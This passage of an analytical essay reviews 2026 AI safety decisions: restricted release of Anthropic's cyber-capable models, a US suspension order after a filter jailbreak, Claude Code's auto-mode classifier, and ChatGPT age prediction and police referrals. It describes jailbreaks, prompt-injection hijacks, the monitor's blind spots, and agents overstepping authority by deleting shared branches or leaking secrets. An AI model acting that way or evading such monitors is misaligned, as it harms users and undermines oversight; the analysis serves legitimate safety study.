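These benchmarks mostly measure the ability to exploit flaws, and the evidence on finding them is mixed. In April, 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline, and in May they recorded 262% more. But Project Glasswing paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity,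 and raised four false alarms.

So Anthropic had good grounds for its claim about exploits and weaker ones for its claim about finding flaws. Exploits were one of its main reasons for restricting the model, so the objection does not undermine the decision. OpenAI soon made a similar choice. Machine Herald (2026) reported that the company required people who wanted its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to apply and have their credentials and intended use checked. This suggests that OpenAI also saw a real danger, although it may instead have seen the same chance of publicity.

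### Large firms first

Most of the launch partners are very large companies. Some, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access also gave them an advantage over smaller competitors. In June, BT became the first UK firm to join publicly, according to Hale (2026) in *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*.

Anthropic can reply that fixing one flaw in Windows or Linux protects far more people than fixing one in a small company's booking system. The $100 million in credits was also substantial, enough to pay for 5,000 searches on the scale of the $20,000 one on OpenBSD, although the credits cost Anthropic less than that because it sets the price.

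On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It chose partners whose software many others rely on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic acknowledged that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need tools like these. With about 200 partners, the programme had reached at most 1 in 1,000 of them.

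The reply about Windows and Linux justifies starting with large firms but not leaving small ones out for long, because a hospital's security also depends on the obscure software that runs its appointment system. Anthropic responded in June by offering everyone a scanning product built on its public models and promising further expansion.

### Rivals close behind

Holding back a model might achieve little if other companies were about to build similar ones. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and could release them without safeguards. The Decoder had also judged that comparable models would probably follow soon.

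The forecast partly supported the programme, because defenders can use even a short lead to fix flaws, and those fixes will remain in place after rivals catch up. The forecast also limits what Anthropic can claim, since restricting one company's model can only delay misuse. Anthropic hadn't specifically trained the model to hack. The skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which every large developer is trying to make.

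Based on Epoch AI's estimate, a model that kept to the earlier trend would have matched Mythos Preview in roughly November 2026, about 7 months after April. A developer ahead of the trend, such as OpenAI, could have matched it sooner.

### A filtered version for everyone

In the post of 2 June, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that it had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described the model's safeguards as robust enough for a general release.

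Anthropic doesn't appear to have explained the change. The two statements are compatible if the first meant safeguards that are both strong and precise. Fable 5's filter was strong but, as the company admitted, stricter than ideal. It blocked searches for flaws as well as exploits, going beyond the April plan. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter's safety margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. In the month before launch, the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem.

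Outside testers were offered a reward for finding a universal jailbreak, but found none in more than 1,000 hours of trying. The AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards one in a brief test. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 without the cyber filter.

Customers also lost some privacy with the release. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on models of this class, including business traffic, for 30 days so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests. It promised to log every time an employee looks at the data and not to train models on it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

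### The US order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone, including the Glasswing partners using Mythos 5. The order didn't cover Anthropic's older models.

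The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

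This is an argument from marginal risk, and it is a good one on the evidence Anthropic published, because the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Still, Fable 5's filter should have blocked the request and didn't, and an official might reasonably have wondered what else would get through. Anthropic answers that the filter has a safety margin, so a trick that unlocks a probably harmless task doesn't necessarily unlock a dangerous one. Outsiders can't weigh the two positions properly, because nearly all the public detail comes from Anthropic, which objected to the order and says the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

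The government first cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" on 26 June, Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic's post doesn't include a figure. The fix therefore inconvenienced programmers, even though the bypass, by Anthropic's own account, had exposed no unusual danger.

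Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and quicker warnings about jailbreaks. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, based on four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first criterion.

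### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

OpenAI complied on 26 June with a preview for a small group of partners whose names it shared with the government. Customers first needed government clearance, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number at around 20 organisations. The administration reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the model. Its criteria for approving customers were unclear, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's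 GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. OpenAI objected to making such previews a standard requirement, the Free Press Journal reported.

Holmberg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House had cleared the model by 8 July and that OpenAI planned to release it the next day.

| | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
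| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decided on the limit | Anthropic | Commerce Department | OpenAI, at the White House's request |
| Who had access | About 50 organisations at first | No customers | About 20 organisations |
| How long it lasted | 9 weeks, until a filtered successor | 19 days | 13 days |

The thirteen-day GPT-5.6 preview was long enough to test the model's safeguards, but too short for defenders to find and fix flaws in much of the world's software. It is therefore better understood as an extra check on the model than as a head start for defenders.

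### Did the delay buy useful time?

Defenders did use the time to find and fix flaws. By early June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates. The Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Not all of this was due to Mythos, since OpenAI and others were also paying for searches.

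Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking flaws, reporting them and writing patches, rather than finding them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that partners find 5,000 serious flaws a month and software makers can fix 1,500. In a two-month head start, makers would fix 3,000 flaws and leave 7,000 unfixed. Doubling the head start would allow another 3,000 fixes, but doubling the number of people writing patches would do the same without withholding the model for longer. Funding maintainers may therefore replace some of the need for delay.

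A patch also helps only those who install it. Publishing one can help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Mythos Preview could turn both known and unknown flaws into exploits. A record month of patches therefore greatly benefits people whose phones update overnight, but it may leave a factory that updates its machines once a year in more danger than before.

The attacks of autumn 2026 mostly hit organisations of the second kind. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Some caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold in a network (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*). Three weeks earlier, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the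 surge in newly found flaws, so the increase was either very recent or slow to show up in reports.

These attacks exploited only known weaknesses. The attackers combined automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Restricting access to Mythos Preview could have done little to stop them, because they didn't need a model that good. Project Glasswing's search for unknown flaws also couldn't protect an organisation that hadn't fixed the flaws already reported.

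This doesn't show that the delay failed, because it was meant to prevent attacks that use new flaws, and the NCSC's account describes no such attacks. The restriction may have prevented them, or criminals might have kept to old flaws anyway because those are easier to exploit. We can't tell which, because we don't know what would have happened after a general release in April. The delay probably gave useful time to the makers of major software and to customers who update quickly, but very little to anyone else.

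That time may be running out. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, after two AI models solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, in which the testers had planted no flaws. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the agency now wants organisations to install patches within hours.

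## Claude Code's auto mode and the replacement of human approval

Besides deciding who could use Mythos Preview, Anthropic had to decide who should approve the actions of Claude Code, its coding tool. Claude Code is an agent that edits files, runs commands and uses the network on a programmer's own computer. It originally asked the programmer to approve nearly every such action. Since August 2026, a second AI model has made most of these decisions by default.

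The foreseeable misuse here is mostly careless. A programmer who has approved a hundred harmless requests stops reading them, and then approves one that deletes a database.

### Approval fatigue

Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times in a day, and the programmer spends 20 seconds on each request. She spends more than an hour reading requests, and the agent sits idle when it needs approval while she is at lunch.

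Most programmers don't seem to read Claude Code's approval requests carefully. They approved 93% of them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. The company calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue" and noticed it within weeks of launching Claude Code, according to its *How we contain Claude across products*.

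A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue, because most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve them too. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that newer models make fewer bad requests. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work but only 3% of requests for single actions. This gap is stronger evidence of fatigue, though people may reject a plan just because they want something different.

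Many users had also stopped reviewing actions. By June 2026, about half of users of the command-line version had written rules that approve some commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic therefore had to compare any replacement for human approval with how people actually reviewed actions.

It had four main options:

| Option | Speed | Main weakness |
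| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask before each action | Slow | People stop reading the requests |
| Run the agent in a sandbox | Fast | Each new ability needs setting up, and work that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation |
| Skip the checks | Fastest | Almost nothing stops a dangerous action |
| Let a classifier approve actions (auto mode) | Fast | The classifier misses some dangerous actions and blocks some harmless ones |

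Anthropic had already built a sandbox, which reduced permission requests by 84% in its own use.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode divides actions into three groups:

1. It always allows actions that only read or search files, along with anything the user has approved through a narrow rule. It suspends rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
2. It allows edits inside the project folder without a check, because programmers can review these later with version control, software that records each change.
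3. It sends everything else to a classifier, including web requests, changes to files outside the project and most shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system.

The classifier is a Claude model that works in two stages, like Anthropic's biology filters. In the first stage, it outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material in the second stage, reasoning step by step before deciding.

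The classifier has a list of actions to block, such as sending internal data outside the company or turning off security logs. It also judges whether the user authorised an action, and treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code), and Claude issued a command to delete branches from the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

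When the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer way, so a wrong block usually requires one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the person has to approve actions again.

### What the classifier is not shown

Anthropic designed auto mode for four causes of harmful action:

- **Overeagerness:** the agent understands the task but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a password it happened to find.
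- **Honest mistakes:** the agent misjudges the effect of an action, for example by taking a shared database for a test copy.
- **Prompt injection:** somebody hides instructions in a file or web page, and the agent follows them instead of the user's.
- **Misalignment:** the agent pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March that it did not currently see this in practice.

It tuned the classifier for overeagerness and honest mistakes, because it had real examples of both from its own staff.

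The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier to approve an action. It also withholds the results of the agent's actions, such as the text of a web page, because an attacker could hide instructions there. A separate filter scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

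Anthropic acknowledges a drawback to this choice. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation in return for better protection against prompt injection.

The company also tried two alternatives. When it showed the classifier everything, the classifier got worse at recognising overeager actions. When it showed only the actions, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things users had plainly asked for. Anthropic is one of the few developers to publish designs it rejected, but it gave no figures for either, so readers can't tell how close the decision was.

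Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, including the project's standing instructions and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, had examined auto mode, and its *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the same dilemma. A monitor needs enough context to judge an action, but more context makes it slower, more expensive and easier to manipulate.

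### The March results

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces wrong blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions. But it also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage had correctly flagged, so the share of overeager actions that get through more than doubles.

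The 17% miss rate is the most important figure in the table and the least certain. It represents nine of the 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%). Anthropic doesn't explain the figure but may have averaged several runs.

The 52 actions also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may be more likely to miss those too.

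The second stage doesn't seem worth adding if a wrong block only forces a retry. If 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, then under the threshold formula the second stage is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 780 times as bad as a wrong block. At ten seconds each, 780 retries take a little over two hours, and losing a company's main database is much worse than losing two hours.

However, after 20 blocks auto mode goes back to asking a tired programmer for approval. With the first stage alone, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach that limit after about 235 checked actions. With both stages, it would take about 5,000. The second stage lets more dangerous actions through, but without it auto mode would keep returning to the human approval it was meant to replace.

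In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes submitted for review) hasn't authorised it to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

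The company called the 17% a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping the checks, but said auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve each action.

### The study of 1,053 testers

By August, Anthropic had much stronger evidence about how people compare with the classifier. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

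| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode stopped 937 (89%). Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone, so adding a person who approves commands out of habit gains almost nothing.

The study also gives the best evidence of approval fatigue. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's block rate stayed the same.

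Anthropic paid for the study and wanted to make auto mode the default, so the result deserves some suspicion. The testers were also working with unfamiliar code and had nothing of their own at risk. A programmer might notice the name of her own database in a command that a stranger would approve. The study could therefore greatly underestimate how often ordinary users catch dangerous commands, but they would have to catch them at about six and a half times the testers' rate to match auto mode.

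A bigger gap is that Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the study. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% from March is reassuring, but it predates several changes that made the classifier stricter. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, included a block. Gusto's engineers considered this a sign that the classifier was working, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were mistakes.

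Anthropic also doesn't say how many different dangerous commands it used. If hundreds of testers saw the same few, the study is good evidence about how people respond but covers only a few of the dangerous commands the classifier might face.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He asked for more independent confirmation.

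### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in ordinary use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model then scored how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

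This comparison is weaker than it looks because it covers only flagged sessions. In a hypothetical case, people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and serious harm occurs in 63 sessions per mode, all of them flagged.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 63 | 63 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

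If Anthropic's systems flagged more of auto mode's harmless sessions, auto mode could look more than twice as safe without preventing anything. They might instead flag fewer, in which case the published figures would understate the benefit. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the total number of sessions in each mode and the number it flagged.

Users also chose their own mode, and those who followed Anthropic's advice would have used manual approval for the riskiest work. This would make manual approval look worse than it is.

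### Tests by outsiders

Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions over two weeks. Anthropic improved the classifier after seeing some of the successful attacks, and Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had withheld. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These figures come from Anthropic, which warns that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% doesn't apply to normal use.

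Apollo's own account focuses on the trade-offs, including when a monitor should intervene. Blocking a risky change as soon as the agent writes it stops some harmless work, while waiting until the agent runs or publishes it leaves fewer chances to prevent harm.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection for Anthropic by trying 72 hidden attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models without auto mode, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The test is therefore good evidence that the models resisted these attacks, but very weak evidence about the classifier.

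OpenAI's rival tool gives a clearer picture of what an automated reviewer can add. Attacks on its GPT-5.6 Sol model succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. (OpenAI had released a newer version of the reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.)

The zero success rate also depends on the choice of attacks. Trajectory Labs had developed them against an older Claude model, while a real attacker would adapt to the current one. And because the 720 attempts repeat 72 scenarios, the success rate on new attacks of the same kind could still be as high as about 4%.

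Independent researchers have reported much worse results. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Johann Rehberger got Claude Code in auto mode to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of his attempts, and that Anthropic told him the product was working as designed. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority on tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions, and attributes the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the different kind of task. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode with other companies' models and found harm in 14.8% of tasks, compared with 19.7% without any approval. However, the agent safely completed only 44% of tasks with auto mode, compared with 57.4% without any approval.

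Auto mode's miss rate therefore ranges from zero to about 80%, depending on the test. Most of the higher figures come from tests that researchers designed to be hard, so they don't predict how often an ordinary user will be harmed. But they show that neither the 89% nor the 17% is a fixed property of the classifier. A team that gives its agent vague instructions should expect worse results than one that states exactly what the agent may change.

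### From an option to the default

Auto mode went from an optional preview to the normal setting in less than five months.

| Date in 2026 | Status of auto mode |
| --- | --- |
| 24 March | Optional preview for customers on the Team plan |
| 10 July | Available to all Claude Code users |
| 14 August | Default for new sessions on individual and Team plans |
| By 28 September | Default on every plan, including through other companies' cloud services |
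| Late October | Planned start as the default in most other Claude apps |

The September change came with version 2.1.283 (Aleinikov, 2026, *Claude Code Modes Compared*). Sessions still start with manual approval in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health privacy law, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

The gain in speed is large. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests by morning. Anthropic says that auto mode users on its business plans submit about 25% more pull requests, but this may be partly because the most productive teams adopted it first.

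As auto mode spread, Anthropic's advice about isolation became less prominent. Anthropic's launch notice, *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. Its later post on containment called auto mode one layer of defence inside a sandbox and "not a substitute for one". The August announcement doesn't repeat this advice, and auto mode doesn't require a sandbox, although users can combine the two.

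The new evidence justifies part of this change. In March, Anthropic could say only that auto mode was better than no checks and possibly worse than careful review. The tester study then showed that typical review was far from careful. But the study compared auto mode with human approval and didn't test whether either is safe enough outside a sandbox.

### High-stakes work

Anthropic set out to test whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". This comparison is reasonable for a default setting, since most people who keep the default are average users, but it is wrong for an engineer who reads every command twice while changing a hospital's patient database. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a comparison with reviewers that careful.

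Suppose an agent with access to a company's live systems attempts one destructive, unauthorised action a month. At a miss rate of 17%, auto mode would let through about two a year, or one to four given the uncertainty in that rate. A reviewer who caught only 13.6%, as the paid testers did, would let through about ten. Auto mode is clearly better, but neither is sufficient for a company that could not survive one such action.

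In August, Anthropic still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also states in its documentation that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. The published reasons therefore support auto mode as a default for routine programming, where most mistakes are easy to undo, but not as a replacement for human review of high-stakes work.

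A default also applies to people who never read the documentation. To reduce this problem, Anthropic has the classifier block releases to live systems, mass deletions of cloud storage and more than 40 other kinds of action unless the user has specifically authorised them. Because the classifier's most common mistake is classifying unauthorised actions as authorised, these rules are least reliable when a user's instructions are vague. Users who want a firmer guarantee can write a rule that forbids a command or always requires a person's approval before it runs.

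Some customers featured by Anthropic limit their use of auto mode. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

The classifier could instead decide which actions a person should review. Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou at Nuro built a prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. On a day with 200 actions, that person would read only about 20 requests and might read them carefully. This arrangement could suit high-stakes work better than either the old default or the new one, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a test of it.

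In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and Claude sent out secret login details in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from the user, so a classifier that looks for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to flag. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files and network addresses the agent could reach would have stopped the leak. It has since instructed the classifier never to approve sending secrets outside, whatever the user says. Preventing the agent from reading secrets is still more reliable, because the classifier can fail to recognise them.

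## ChatGPT, users' privacy and the decision to call the police

OpenAI's monitoring systems scan what people tell ChatGPT about their work, their health and the people they are angry with, whereas auto mode's classifier checks an agent's commands. A mistake in monitoring ChatGPT can send police to the wrong home or leave a real threat unreported. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, published in September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), conceded that "some of our principles are in conflict" and ranked them differently for adults and teenagers.

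### How OpenAI ranked privacy, freedom and safety

Altman compares talking to ChatGPT with talking to a doctor or lawyer, and wants the law to protect these conversations equally. But he allows automated systems to look for serious misuse, and staff to read conversations that involve a threat to someone's life, a plan to harm others or a danger to society, such as a massive cyberattack. He says adults should otherwise be free to use ChatGPT as they want, "within very broad bounds of safety".

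For teenagers, safety comes before both privacy and freedom.

| | Adults | Teenagers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy | Strong, with exceptions for the gravest dangers | Comes after safety |
| Freedom | As wide as possible without causing harm | Comes after safety |
| Flirtatious talk | If the user asks for it | Never |
| Help with a story that depicts a suicide | Yes | No |

If a teenager has suicidal thoughts, OpenAI will try to contact the parents. If it can't reach them and harm is imminent, it will contact the authorities.

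The ranking for adults is less complete. Altman lists the dangers that can override an adult's privacy, but not how likely or imminent they must be. He mentions review by staff but not calls to the police, although OpenAI was already considering police referrals by then.

Vaishnavi J (2025), in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, called OpenAI "unusually candid" about its trade-offs, but noted that lawsuits and bad headlines had forced it to address the subject. She used to run youth policy at Meta and now advises companies on age checks, so she has a commercial interest in the topic. Her main criticism is that treating safety and privacy as opposites can hide options that serve both. For example, a phone could estimate its owner's age without sending the data anywhere, or a cryptographic proof could confirm that someone is an adult without revealing anything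 else. The ICO's method for trade-offs would have required OpenAI to look for such options first, but Altman doesn't discuss any.

### Guessing who is under 18

To apply different rules to teenagers, OpenAI has to know which users are teenagers, and some of them lie about their date of birth. In January 2026 it began using a model to estimate which users are teenagers. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the model's signals, which include the age of the account, the times of day the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. The current help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics users talk about.

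None of these signals proves anyone's age. Someone asking about algebra at midnight from a new account could be a 15-year-old or a nurse taking an evening course.

When OpenAI isn't confident of a user's age, or has incomplete information, it treats the user as under 18. It announced this rule in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), published the same day as Altman's statement. OpenAI would rather mistake an adult for a minor than the reverse, but it hasn't published how confident it needs to be, so outsiders can't tell how strong that preference is.

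The teenage version of ChatGPT limits graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or violent role play, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. In August 2026, OpenAI relaunched it as ChatGPT for Teens and began automatically enrolling every user it detects as under 18 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*).

If the model mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult can correct the error through Persona, an outside age-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Altman called asking adults for ID "a privacy compromise" but "a worthy tradeoff".

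The check also benefits privacy, because OpenAI stops predicting a person's age once Persona has verified it. An adult can therefore either show her face once to a company she may not know or let OpenAI keep inferring her age from her habits. If she doesn't verify her age, OpenAI may still move her to the teenage version based on a later prediction, even after she has used the adult one for months.

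Some adults object to the choice. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes paying subscribers who were placed in the teenage version, and quotes one user who would rather delete the account than send a selfie. These complaints show that ChatGPT mistakes some adults for teenagers, but not how often.

### The 12% figure

News stories about age prediction often say that it misclassifies 12% of minors as adults. Both The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* and Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT's planned "adult mode" caused concern within OpenAI*, take the figure from the same Wall Street Journal report from March 2026. The Decoder says the system made this error in roughly 12% of cases "at times". Keegan omits "at times", which makes a temporary result look like a fixed property of the system.

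OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a newer figure. Its help page says age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate for teenagers classed as adults or for adults classed as teenagers.

The Decoder also reports that about 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week. If the system misclassified 12% of them, it would treat about 12 million as adults. This is only a rough estimate, because OpenAI already protects teenagers who give their real age, and the 12% may come from a test group that doesn't resemble teenage users as a whole.

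The 12% error rate attracted attention because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" with erotic chat. Misclassifying teenagers as adults does much more harm if they can then use an erotic chatbot than if they only get fewer warnings about dieting. OpenAI's advisory board on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan in January, partly because minors would gain access. OpenAI postponed the feature indefinitely in early March, citing other priorities, internal concerns and technical problems.

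Moving the threshold can reduce the 12%, but it makes things worse for adults. Suppose a service has 100,000 teenage and 900,000 adult users. The numbers in this table are invented, except for the 12%.

| | Lenient | Middle | Cautious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of teenagers treated as adults | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Share of adults treated as teenagers | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| Teenagers in the adult version | 30,000 | 12,000 | 4,000 |
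| Adults in the teenage version | 9,000 | 45,000 | 135,000 |
| Adults' share of users in the teenage version | 11% | 34% | 58% |

Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one protects 18,000 more teenagers and restricts 36,000 more adults, or two for each teenager. The cautious setting protects another 8,000 teenagers and restricts another 90,000 adults, or about 11 for each teenager. Under the threshold formula, the cautious setting is worth it only if exposing a teenager is more than 11 times as bad as restricting an adult. Altman's ranking suggests that OpenAI would accept a high ratio, but he doesn't give one.

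The cautious setting is also worse for privacy. If half of the misclassified adults verify their age, 67,500 people send Persona a selfie or an ID, compared with 22,500 under the middle setting.

Adults wrongly placed in the teenage version of ChatGPT will complain to OpenAI far more often than teenagers wrongly given the adult version, who have little reason to report the mistake. If OpenAI adjusted its threshold for treating users as adults in response to these complaints, it would gradually make the threshold too lenient, so it needs to test its age-prediction system on people whose ages it knows.

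The value of classifying a teenager correctly also depends on whether the teenage version works. The Youth AI Safety Institute, which is linked to the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the August launch. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rates ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. The teenage version reliably refused explicit sexual role play. But parents got no alerts when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent. If these results are typical, a more cautious threshold would restrict many adults, and the additional teenagers placed in the teenage version would get less protection than their parents expect.

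### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

OpenAI's decisions about when to call the police became public after a mass shooting in Canada. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself. Five of the dead were students at the local secondary school and one was an educational assistant there. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

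The most authoritative account of what OpenAI knew is a letter to Canada's AI minister, dated 26 February, from Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy. O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system detected the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and that staff then reviewed whether it had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not refer it to the police because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

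O'Leary's letter doesn't describe the conversations or mention any disagreement among staff. Other accounts do, with increasing force:

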